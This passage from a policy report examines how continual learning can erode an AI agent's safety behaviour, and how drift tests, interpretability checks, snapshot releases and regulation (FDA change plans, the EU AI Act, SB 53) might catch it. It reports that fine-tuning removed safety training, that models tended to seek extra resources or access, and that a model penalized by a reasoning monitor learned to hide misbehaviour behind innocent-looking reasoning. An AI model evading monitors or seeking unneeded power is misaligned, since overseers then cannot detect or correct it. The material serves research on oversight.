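
Here *b* and *b′* are the scores of the original and current models, φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier answers how to tell the two models apart, and ε is the amount of drift the auditor will tolerate. If the real drift is within that tolerance, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every prompt, for as long as necessary, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

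If φ(b) − φ(b′) is 0.1 on every prompt, the wealth passes 20 after 32 prompts with no tolerance, and after 67 with ε set to 0.05. Richter and colleagues tested the method on three open models whose safety training they had removed by fine-tuning. It usually needed only hundreds of prompts to detect the change. For Llama 3, it detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and false alarms stayed below 5%.

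The result also depends on how the auditor runs the model. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. He then asked questions to test whether the model would seek more resources, access or independence than its task required. The table shows how many percentage points less often the model gave the acceptable answer than a copy trained only on correct medical advice.

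| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

With reasoning on, the drift was too small to detect until 90% of the answers were harmful, but the same weights drifted steadily with reasoning off as the harmful share grew. A company that tested the model with reasoning on and later switched it off to save money would deploy a much worse model than the one it tested. In an earlier trial run, an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change, because the drift was concentrated in a few of them.

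With 30 questions, each in six wordings, Kaplan could reliably detect a drift of about 3 points when Qwen reasoned. For Qwen without reasoning and for Llama 3.1, which has no reasoning phase, the drift had to be 6.5 to 11 points. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions. Kaplan tested only two small models, in conversation and not as agents, but his results show that a meaningful drift limit has to specify the behaviour, the settings and the smallest change the test can detect.

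Applying such limits to individual agents would be much harder. If each of a million customers had a separate learning CodeBot, one round of Kaplan's 180 prompts would produce 180 million answers to score. A 5% false-alarm rate could flag up to 50,000 unchanged copies. Drift limits therefore look practical for a shared system, but a company with individual agents would probably have to test a sample of them.

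### Logs and protected parts

Barez also proposes that companies log what an agent learns. For robots, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording the model version, instruction, sensor readings, action and outcome of each interaction, plus anything unusual and any human intervention. Shao and colleagues used their logs to trace their agent's collapse to one refund. But people can use a log to explain a failure only after someone has noticed it. When an agent learns by changing its weights, the log contains the experience it learned from but not what it learned.

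Barez also suggests dividing an agent into a stable part that holds its safe habits and a changeable part that learns. Lyft's matcher is divided this way, but a language model is much harder to divide. Researchers have tried freezing the weights most involved in refusals while training the rest of the model. According to *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), earlier studies found that this doesn't keep a model safe. This may be because, as in the delivery-time example, freezing one weight doesn't protect a behaviour that also depends on others.

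*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) describes a less rigid kind of protection for guard models, which screen the inputs and outputs of other AI systems. Before fine-tuning, the method finds directions in the guard model's internal activity that separate harmful text from harmless text, then keeps them as a fixed reference while the weights change. Gradient routing is more ambitious because it builds the division into training. But researchers have used it to make unwanted lessons removable, and they would still have to show that it can protect good habits through months of new lessons.

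### Releasing tested snapshots

A company can let an agent keep learning in-house and release a fixed copy at intervals, so that each released version stays the same after testing. *Physical AI* recommends this for robots. Developers would update the model offline, test it on old and new tasks and on safety rules, and deploy it only if it met criteria set in advance. Cursor already does something similar with its coding agent. This remedy has the most practical experience behind it, but it works only if the release tests detect what the update has damaged.

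Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) examined that problem in *ContinualDrive*, using two programs that plan a car's path. They trained each program on seven groups of recorded driving scenarios, one after another, and compared the results with those of the original version in two kinds of test. An open-loop test compares the planned path with the one the human driver took in the recording. A closed-loop test lets the program drive in a simulator for 20 seconds, so an early mistake affects what happens next.

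One of the programs, PlanTF, went through 12 series of updates. A release rule based on the open-loop test would have approved 6 of the 12 final versions. In the simulator, all 12 scored below the original, though some differences were within the margin of error. An agent's developers could make the same mistake by testing it on single questions when its real work is long tasks in which each step depends on the last.

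Average pass rates also hid many changes in individual results. In the main series, a typical PlanTF update changed the result, from pass to fail or the reverse, on 26% to 29% of the scenarios outside the group it had just learned, while the overall pass rate on those scenarios fell by at most 6 percentage points. Some of these changes were probably due to chance, since two training runs that differed only in their random starting point disagreed on 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios. Even so, a stable average is little help to a customer whose most important task has stopped working. Li and colleagues recommend comparing every update with the version in service, counting the cases that used to pass and now fail, and keeping one group of test scenarios out of training.

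The experiments simulated the updates with existing recordings, and a different training recipe might have done better. None of the 24 main runs, across both programs, measurably improved on the original in the simulator. The results therefore show how tests can miss damage, but not how often a successful product would suffer it.

Behdin and colleagues object to periodic retraining on other grounds. They picture an agent's performance as a sawtooth, declining after each release and jumping back up at the next. They would prefer an agent that decides when and how to update without human intervention. That could keep performance steadier, but the interval between releases also gives people time to test an update and reject it.

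### Looking inside the model

Barez compares today's evaluations to a driving test for a car that rebuilds itself afterwards. He wants engineers to check whether the brakes are still connected. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produced a model's refusals, they could check those features after every batch of updates instead of trying thousands of prompts. They might also notice damage before it affected the model's answers.

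Early versions of such checks exist. OpenAI's toxic persona feature sometimes revealed misalignment before the test questions did. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a 2025 method called persona vectors, which finds directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery. The method can predict how fine-tuning will shift those traits and flag training data likely to cause the shift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) proposes a similar measure of how far a model has moved from its usual assistant character, which could be taken while the model is in use.

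Kaplan's experiment provides some of the best evidence for this approach. He used published code to track seven traits inside Qwen, and the readings moved steadily as the harmful share of the training data grew. The model's answers with reasoning on gave no such warning. However, he took the readings with reasoning off, so they show an underlying tendency that the model's reasoning mostly kept out of its answers.

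Internal checks require access to the model's internals, which customers and outside evaluators often lack. *Nautilus Compass* offers a substitute that compares prompts with written examples, without looking inside the model. Learning could also change how a model represents a trait, so that an old measurement no longer tracks it. Barez says there are no mature methods for following a feature through long periods of learning. For now, internal checks are a useful addition to tests of behaviour but can't replace them.

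### What learning could make easier

Learning agents could also be easier to oversee in some ways. If an agent writes its memories in ordinary language, a monitor can read them along with its reasoning and actions. A commenter on *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal more about its values than what it says, because the choice is harder to fake. Careless training might remove this advantage. Kaplan cites an experiment in which researchers penalized a model whenever a monitor caught misbehaviour in its written reasoning. The model learned to misbehave while writing reasoning that looked innocent, and an agent could presumably learn to write innocent-looking memories too.

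Memory might also help an honest agent explain itself. Some reasoning models lose their earlier reasoning once they have answered, so they may not have the information to explain why they did something. An agent with detailed memories of its work could give a better explanation.

The post also expresses the hope that when an agent handles a new situation badly, its developer could retrain it at once instead of adding another line to its standing instructions. It acknowledges that a method that teaches skills well may not teach good conduct equally well. A fix that reached users within hours would also leave little time to find out what else it had changed.

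## Rules that assume a fixed system and rules that allow change

A regulator who approves a product normally approves one version of it. In his article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez argues that the EU AI Act, the UK's approach and US executive orders all assume there is a line between developing a system and deploying it. There is no obvious place to draw that line for an agent that keeps learning. CodeBot might count as a new version after a million conversations, after ten million, or never. Medical device regulators have worked on this problem since at least 2019, and their answer is to approve certain changes in advance.

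### Locked and adaptive devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device, and it distinguishes locked algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm always gives the same output for the same input. According to MedDeviceGuide, an online guide for manufacturers, most AI devices the FDA has authorized are locked.

This standard is stricter than requiring fixed weights. A program that classifies X-rays usually meets it, because its only input is the image. An agent that keeps notes doesn't, and neither does a language model that chooses its words partly at random.

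A manufacturer must normally apply to the FDA again before releasing a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Alternatively, the manufacturer can describe future changes in a plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. If the FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA proposed this approach in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how the approach works for AI, and the FDA issued the current edition in August 2025.

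### What a change control plan contains

A plan has three parts:

- a description of modifications, which lists each planned change, the reason for it and how the changed device should perform;
- a modification protocol, which explains how the manufacturer will manage its data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with the pass marks set in advance;
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

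The FDA recommends keeping changes few and specific, and linking each one to a test. The test data must not include any data used to train the model, and should generally come from several sites that supplied no training data. The manufacturer also has to explain how it will tell users what has changed.

A device that departs from its plan generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

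Another rule limits how far devices can drift from versions the FDA has reviewed. Many devices reach the American market because their manufacturers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If the older device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version of the older one that the FDA reviewed, before any changes were made under the plan. Otherwise, the older device could change in small steps, and each new device could be compared with its latest version. A changed version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

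A plan can even cover a device whose software updates its model automatically, which the FDA's 2024 guidance calls "continuous learning". The manufacturer has to say which changes will be automatic, and the agency suggests setting boundaries on them. But the FDA promises only to consider such plans, warns that they add complexity, and recommends discussing them with its staff first.

American rules therefore allow a medical device to change, but its manufacturer must predict how. That is feasible for a program with one job. CodeBot's developer could promise to keep CodeBot's knowledge of package managers up to date, but could hardly list everything CodeBot might learn from six months with thousands of customers.

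### One device and its second version

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, examines CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. It reports either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive", and doctors consider the result alongside other evidence.

The FDA authorized the first version in 2024. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* describes a test on 300 patients, 137 of whom had the thin-slice scans that the device is meant for. Among those 137, Fibresolve recognized 55% of the patients who had the disease, while a panel of experts working without biopsy results recognized 20%. Fibresolve also wrongly flagged 18% of the patients who didn't have the disease, compared with the panel's 5%. The agency saw a "small probable benefit". Because the scans dated from 2005 to 2018, it required a study on modern scans after release.

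Imvaria submitted a change control plan on 30 June 2025, and the FDA cleared it on 7 November (FDA, 2025). The plan allows three kinds of change: a different model architecture, new training data, and inputs in addition to the scan. At a minimum, each new version must perform no worse than the one before, within a margin set in advance.

Imvaria has since used the plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the company's chief executive, describes a second version with an additional neural network. The new network takes as inputs the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. If the breathing measurement is missing, the first version runs alone.

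The researchers ran both versions on the original 300 patients. To pass, the second version had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the first, even at the pessimistic end of the margin of error.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with IPF whom it flagged | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without IPF whom it didn't flag | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

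The second version passed easily, since neither interval comes near −10. Both intervals include zero, though, so the test doesn't show that the new version is better. The published percentages imply that the two versions disagreed on 10 of the 300 patients, and that the new one was right on eight and the old one on two.

Using the same patients made the comparison fair, but it couldn't answer the FDA's question about modern scans, because the scans were still from 2005 to 2018. Also, if Imvaria tested many future versions on the same 300 people, it could end up choosing one that happened to suit those patients.

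The plan limits how far two numbers can drift. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues explain that every version must meet the targets set for the original device as well as the limit on each step. With only the limit on each step, a series of updates could each lose a little accuracy and still pass, and the losses could add up.

Fibresolve doesn't learn from the hospitals that use it, so it isn't a learning system in the sense that CodeBot might be. People built a second fixed version, tested it and prepared it for release, and because of the plan they didn't have to submit another application.

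Few AI devices have such a plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports on research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who found that of 794 AI devices the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4%) had an authorized plan. They call this a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers to using these plans have not been identified. Only 72% of the plans reported all three required parts and a way of notifying users.

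Eglovitch doesn't separate plans for automatic learning from plans for ordinary updates. So at most 43 devices from those three years have permission to make significant changes to themselves without a release step, and possibly none do.

### Aircraft

European aviation guidance has been stricter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's March 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train offline and freeze before approval, but not models that learn in operation.

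Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design, and a manufacturer needs approval to change it. A component that learned in flight would alter the approved design with every lesson, and two aircraft that left the factory identical would soon differ. After an accident, an airline would also find it hard to work out which version had been flying. A frozen model avoids these problems, and the manufacturer can still retrain it on the ground and seek approval for the result.

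### What the EU AI Act allows

The EU AI Act accounts for some systems continuing to learn, and defines an AI system as one that may adapt after deployment. The Act's most detailed requirements are for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling one, the company that provides it must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against those requirements.

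Article 43(4) requires a new assessment of the system after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation.

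This resembles the FDA's approach, which *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* calls the most developed external reference point. But the Act doesn't specify how much detail the provider must give. A provider of hiring software might write that the system "will adapt to each employer's preferences", which could cover almost anything. It might instead limit how far the software's rankings could move for a fixed set of test applications, which an assessor could check. The same paper notes that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the EU's separate law on medical devices. A company selling medical software that learns would have to work with two different sets of rules about change.

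For systems that keep learning in use, Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Suppose the hiring software learns from how well new employees perform. It gets results only for people the employer hired, often on its own recommendation. If it wrongly rejects applicants from a certain college, it will never receive the evidence that would correct it. The provision suits this kind of loop well but doesn't specifically address a system that forgets how to refuse harmful requests, although the Act's general requirements on accuracy and robustness might still apply.

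The wording covers changes to a *system*, so it doesn't appear to be limited to weights. An agent's growing notes could in principle amount to a substantial modification if they affected its compliance. Nobody has much experience of applying these provisions, because the high-risk requirements haven't taken effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

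General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules, which began to apply in August 2025. Another company that modifies such a model may take on a provider's duties for the modified version. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use computing power as the main test. The company becomes a provider if its modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

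That is a very high bar for the changes described in this report. Suppose a developer trained the original model on 15 trillion tokens, and another company fine-tunes it on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each. The fine-tuning adds 3 million tokens. If each token takes the same amount of computation, that is

3,000,000 ÷ 15,000,000,000,000 = one five-millionth

of the original training. Yet 6,000 examples of insecure code or bad advice were enough to make GPT-4o broadly misaligned. The Commission's test determines who has a provider's duties, and a threshold that caught every small fine-tune would burden thousands of harmless projects. It just isn't a measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Notes and new tools involve no training at all, so they don't count towards the third.

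### Who decides that a frontier model has changed

American states have begun to regulate the most powerful models, often called frontier models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

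The law leaves much of the meaning of "substantially modified" to developers. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer could decide that a certain amount of drift in deployment counts, or that only named releases do. Memory adds nothing to the training total, so an agent could accumulate a year of notes without getting closer to the law's threshold.

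Companies' own frameworks have used broader triggers. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models, agentic systems that substantially advance what AI can do, and significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model. A major new memory feature could qualify if it meant the earlier safety report no longer reasonably applied. That test would be harder to apply to a memory feature that stayed the same while the notes stored in it grew.

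Anthropic once used a trigger that suits gradual change better. Earlier editions of its Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated, even if the company hadn't trained a much larger model. Version 3.0, in force since February 2026, reorganized the policy around safety roadmaps and risk reports. With a deadline based on time, nobody needs to detect a change before testing for it. But six months is a long time for a product like Cursor's coding agent, which can get new weights every five hours.

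### Continual learning and the law

Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2025), a law professor at Georgetown University, examines what would happen to these rules if models could learn from each user in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*. He starts with laws that use training compute to pick out the models worth regulating, as parts of the AI Act and SB 53 do. Training compute is a rough stand-in for what a model can do, and the original figure becomes a worse guide if the model keeps gaining abilities after release. There would also be at least as many models as users, which he thinks could end regulation by model.

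Audits would also become less useful. An auditor might find that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, but the model might then slowly learn how from months of use at a pharmaceutical company.

His main example concerns liability. An AI company takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software firm retrains the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent uses the retrained model every day. Over time, the agent unintentionally teaches the model to discriminate against clients. The agent caused the change but probably couldn't have foreseen it. The AI company knows the most about such risks but no longer controls what the model learns. The software firm falls in between, knowing something about both the model and the industry.

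Today, the companies that understand frontier models best usually also determine the models' abilities and safeguards, so they are a sensible target for regulation. Wilf-Townsend argues that learning in deployment would separate knowledge of the models from control over them. It would also weaken a popular alternative to regulating models, which is to regulate developers' policies and practices, because good practices during development are less of a guarantee if the important changes come later.

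How much control the AI company would lose depends on where the learning takes place. The company can still monitor, limit or reset each user's version if it runs on the company's servers, but not if people keep their own versions on their own computers. Wilf-Townsend raises this as an open question, and it probably matters more to his argument than the learning method does.

He calls all this speculative and allows that continual learning might amount to little more than better memory. But better memory is already enough to cause some of these problems. Shao and colleagues found that stored strategies weakened a coding agent's refusals. An insurance assistant that kept notes on which applications its user approved could pick up the user's bias in the same way, though an investigator could at least read the notes.

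### Change around the model

A position paper from June 2026 makes a broader argument, much of which applies to models with fixed weights. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, define non-model gains as improvements that don't come from advances in the underlying model. They describe three kinds:

- **Inference gains** come from using more computing power to answer. With one such technique, a small open model with 4 billion weights performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini.
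- **Systems gains** come from tools, scaffolds and similar additions. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown security flaw.
- **Asset gains** come from combining a model with something its developer never had, such as classified data or a government's knowledge of nuclear physics.

Before releasing a model, a developer tries to draw out everything it can do to judge its risks. Goemans and colleagues argue that this is becoming harder because outsiders can find a better scaffold after release. Training a frontier model is expensive, but building a scaffold can be cheap, and anyone can copy a published one. The ARC-AGI-3 results fit this argument, since GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on which harness it used.

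The paper treats continual learning, mostly in the sense of changes to the weights, as a future problem. It raises the same concern as Barez, that these changes could erase a model's safety training. The three main categories are about *capabilities*, so they don't quite cover an agent that gains no new ability but becomes more willing to misuse the ones it has. Shao and colleagues' experiments suggest that rules would have to cover that kind of change too.

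Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the underlying model still matters most. On this view, a regulator who controls models at or near the frontier controls most of the danger, because most of the impressive scaffolds, including Big Sleep, ran on such models. They reply that as widely available models improve, more people will be able to do dangerous things, even if the very best results still require a frontier model. They want to add to the rules for models, not replace them. Most of the team works at Google DeepMind, whose models these rules cover and which could benefit if other companies took on more of the responsibility. The argument may still be sound, but this connection is a reason to look closely at who would carry the new duties.

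### Rules that follow a system after release

For models themselves, Goemans and colleagues recommend a more realistic test. Evaluators would estimate what someone with a given budget could get from a model in a given time, rather than the most it could ever do. Developers would also watch public benchmarks and code repositories for new techniques, and retest their released models when one appeared. This monitoring would cover CodeBot's published scaffolds, but not what it had privately learned from one customer.

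The paper also covers rules for others in the chain. A company that builds an unusually capable agent on someone else's model could have to test the whole agent, because it can best judge what the agent can do. Most products don't add dangerous abilities, so the difficulty is finding the few that do. Rules could also limit what each agent may access and give it an identifier so that investigators could trace its actions. Cloud companies might look for suspicious patterns of computing, though according to the paper, nobody has studied in depth whether this is technically, legally or commercially feasible.

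Goemans and colleagues accept that some of these ideas may prove unworkable, but they think waiting until the existing rules had clearly failed would be riskier. Critics could say that the ideas are premature and would produce an expensive patchwork.

Wilf-Townsend expects learning systems to create pressure for continuous monitoring, perhaps of each user's own version. Barez suggests replacing one-off approval with continuous certification, in which a regulator could see a system's behaviour in real time. An agent's notes may contain a company's code, a patient's symptoms or a client's finances, so inspecting every copy would expose private information to the regulator. Wilf-Townsend recognizes this problem and mentions that rules could also govern how developers let their models change.

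The FDA's plans already work that way. The regulator reviews the procedure for changing a device and the tests each change must pass, and doesn't need to see individual patients' scans as they arrive. A rule for general agents could take the same approach without requiring a list of every future lesson. It might require a developer to state which parts of an agent can change, how far measured behaviour may move, and what happens if it moves further. Stating which parts can change would be easy, but setting a limit on behaviour would depend on tests of drift that researchers have so far tried mainly on small models in conversation.
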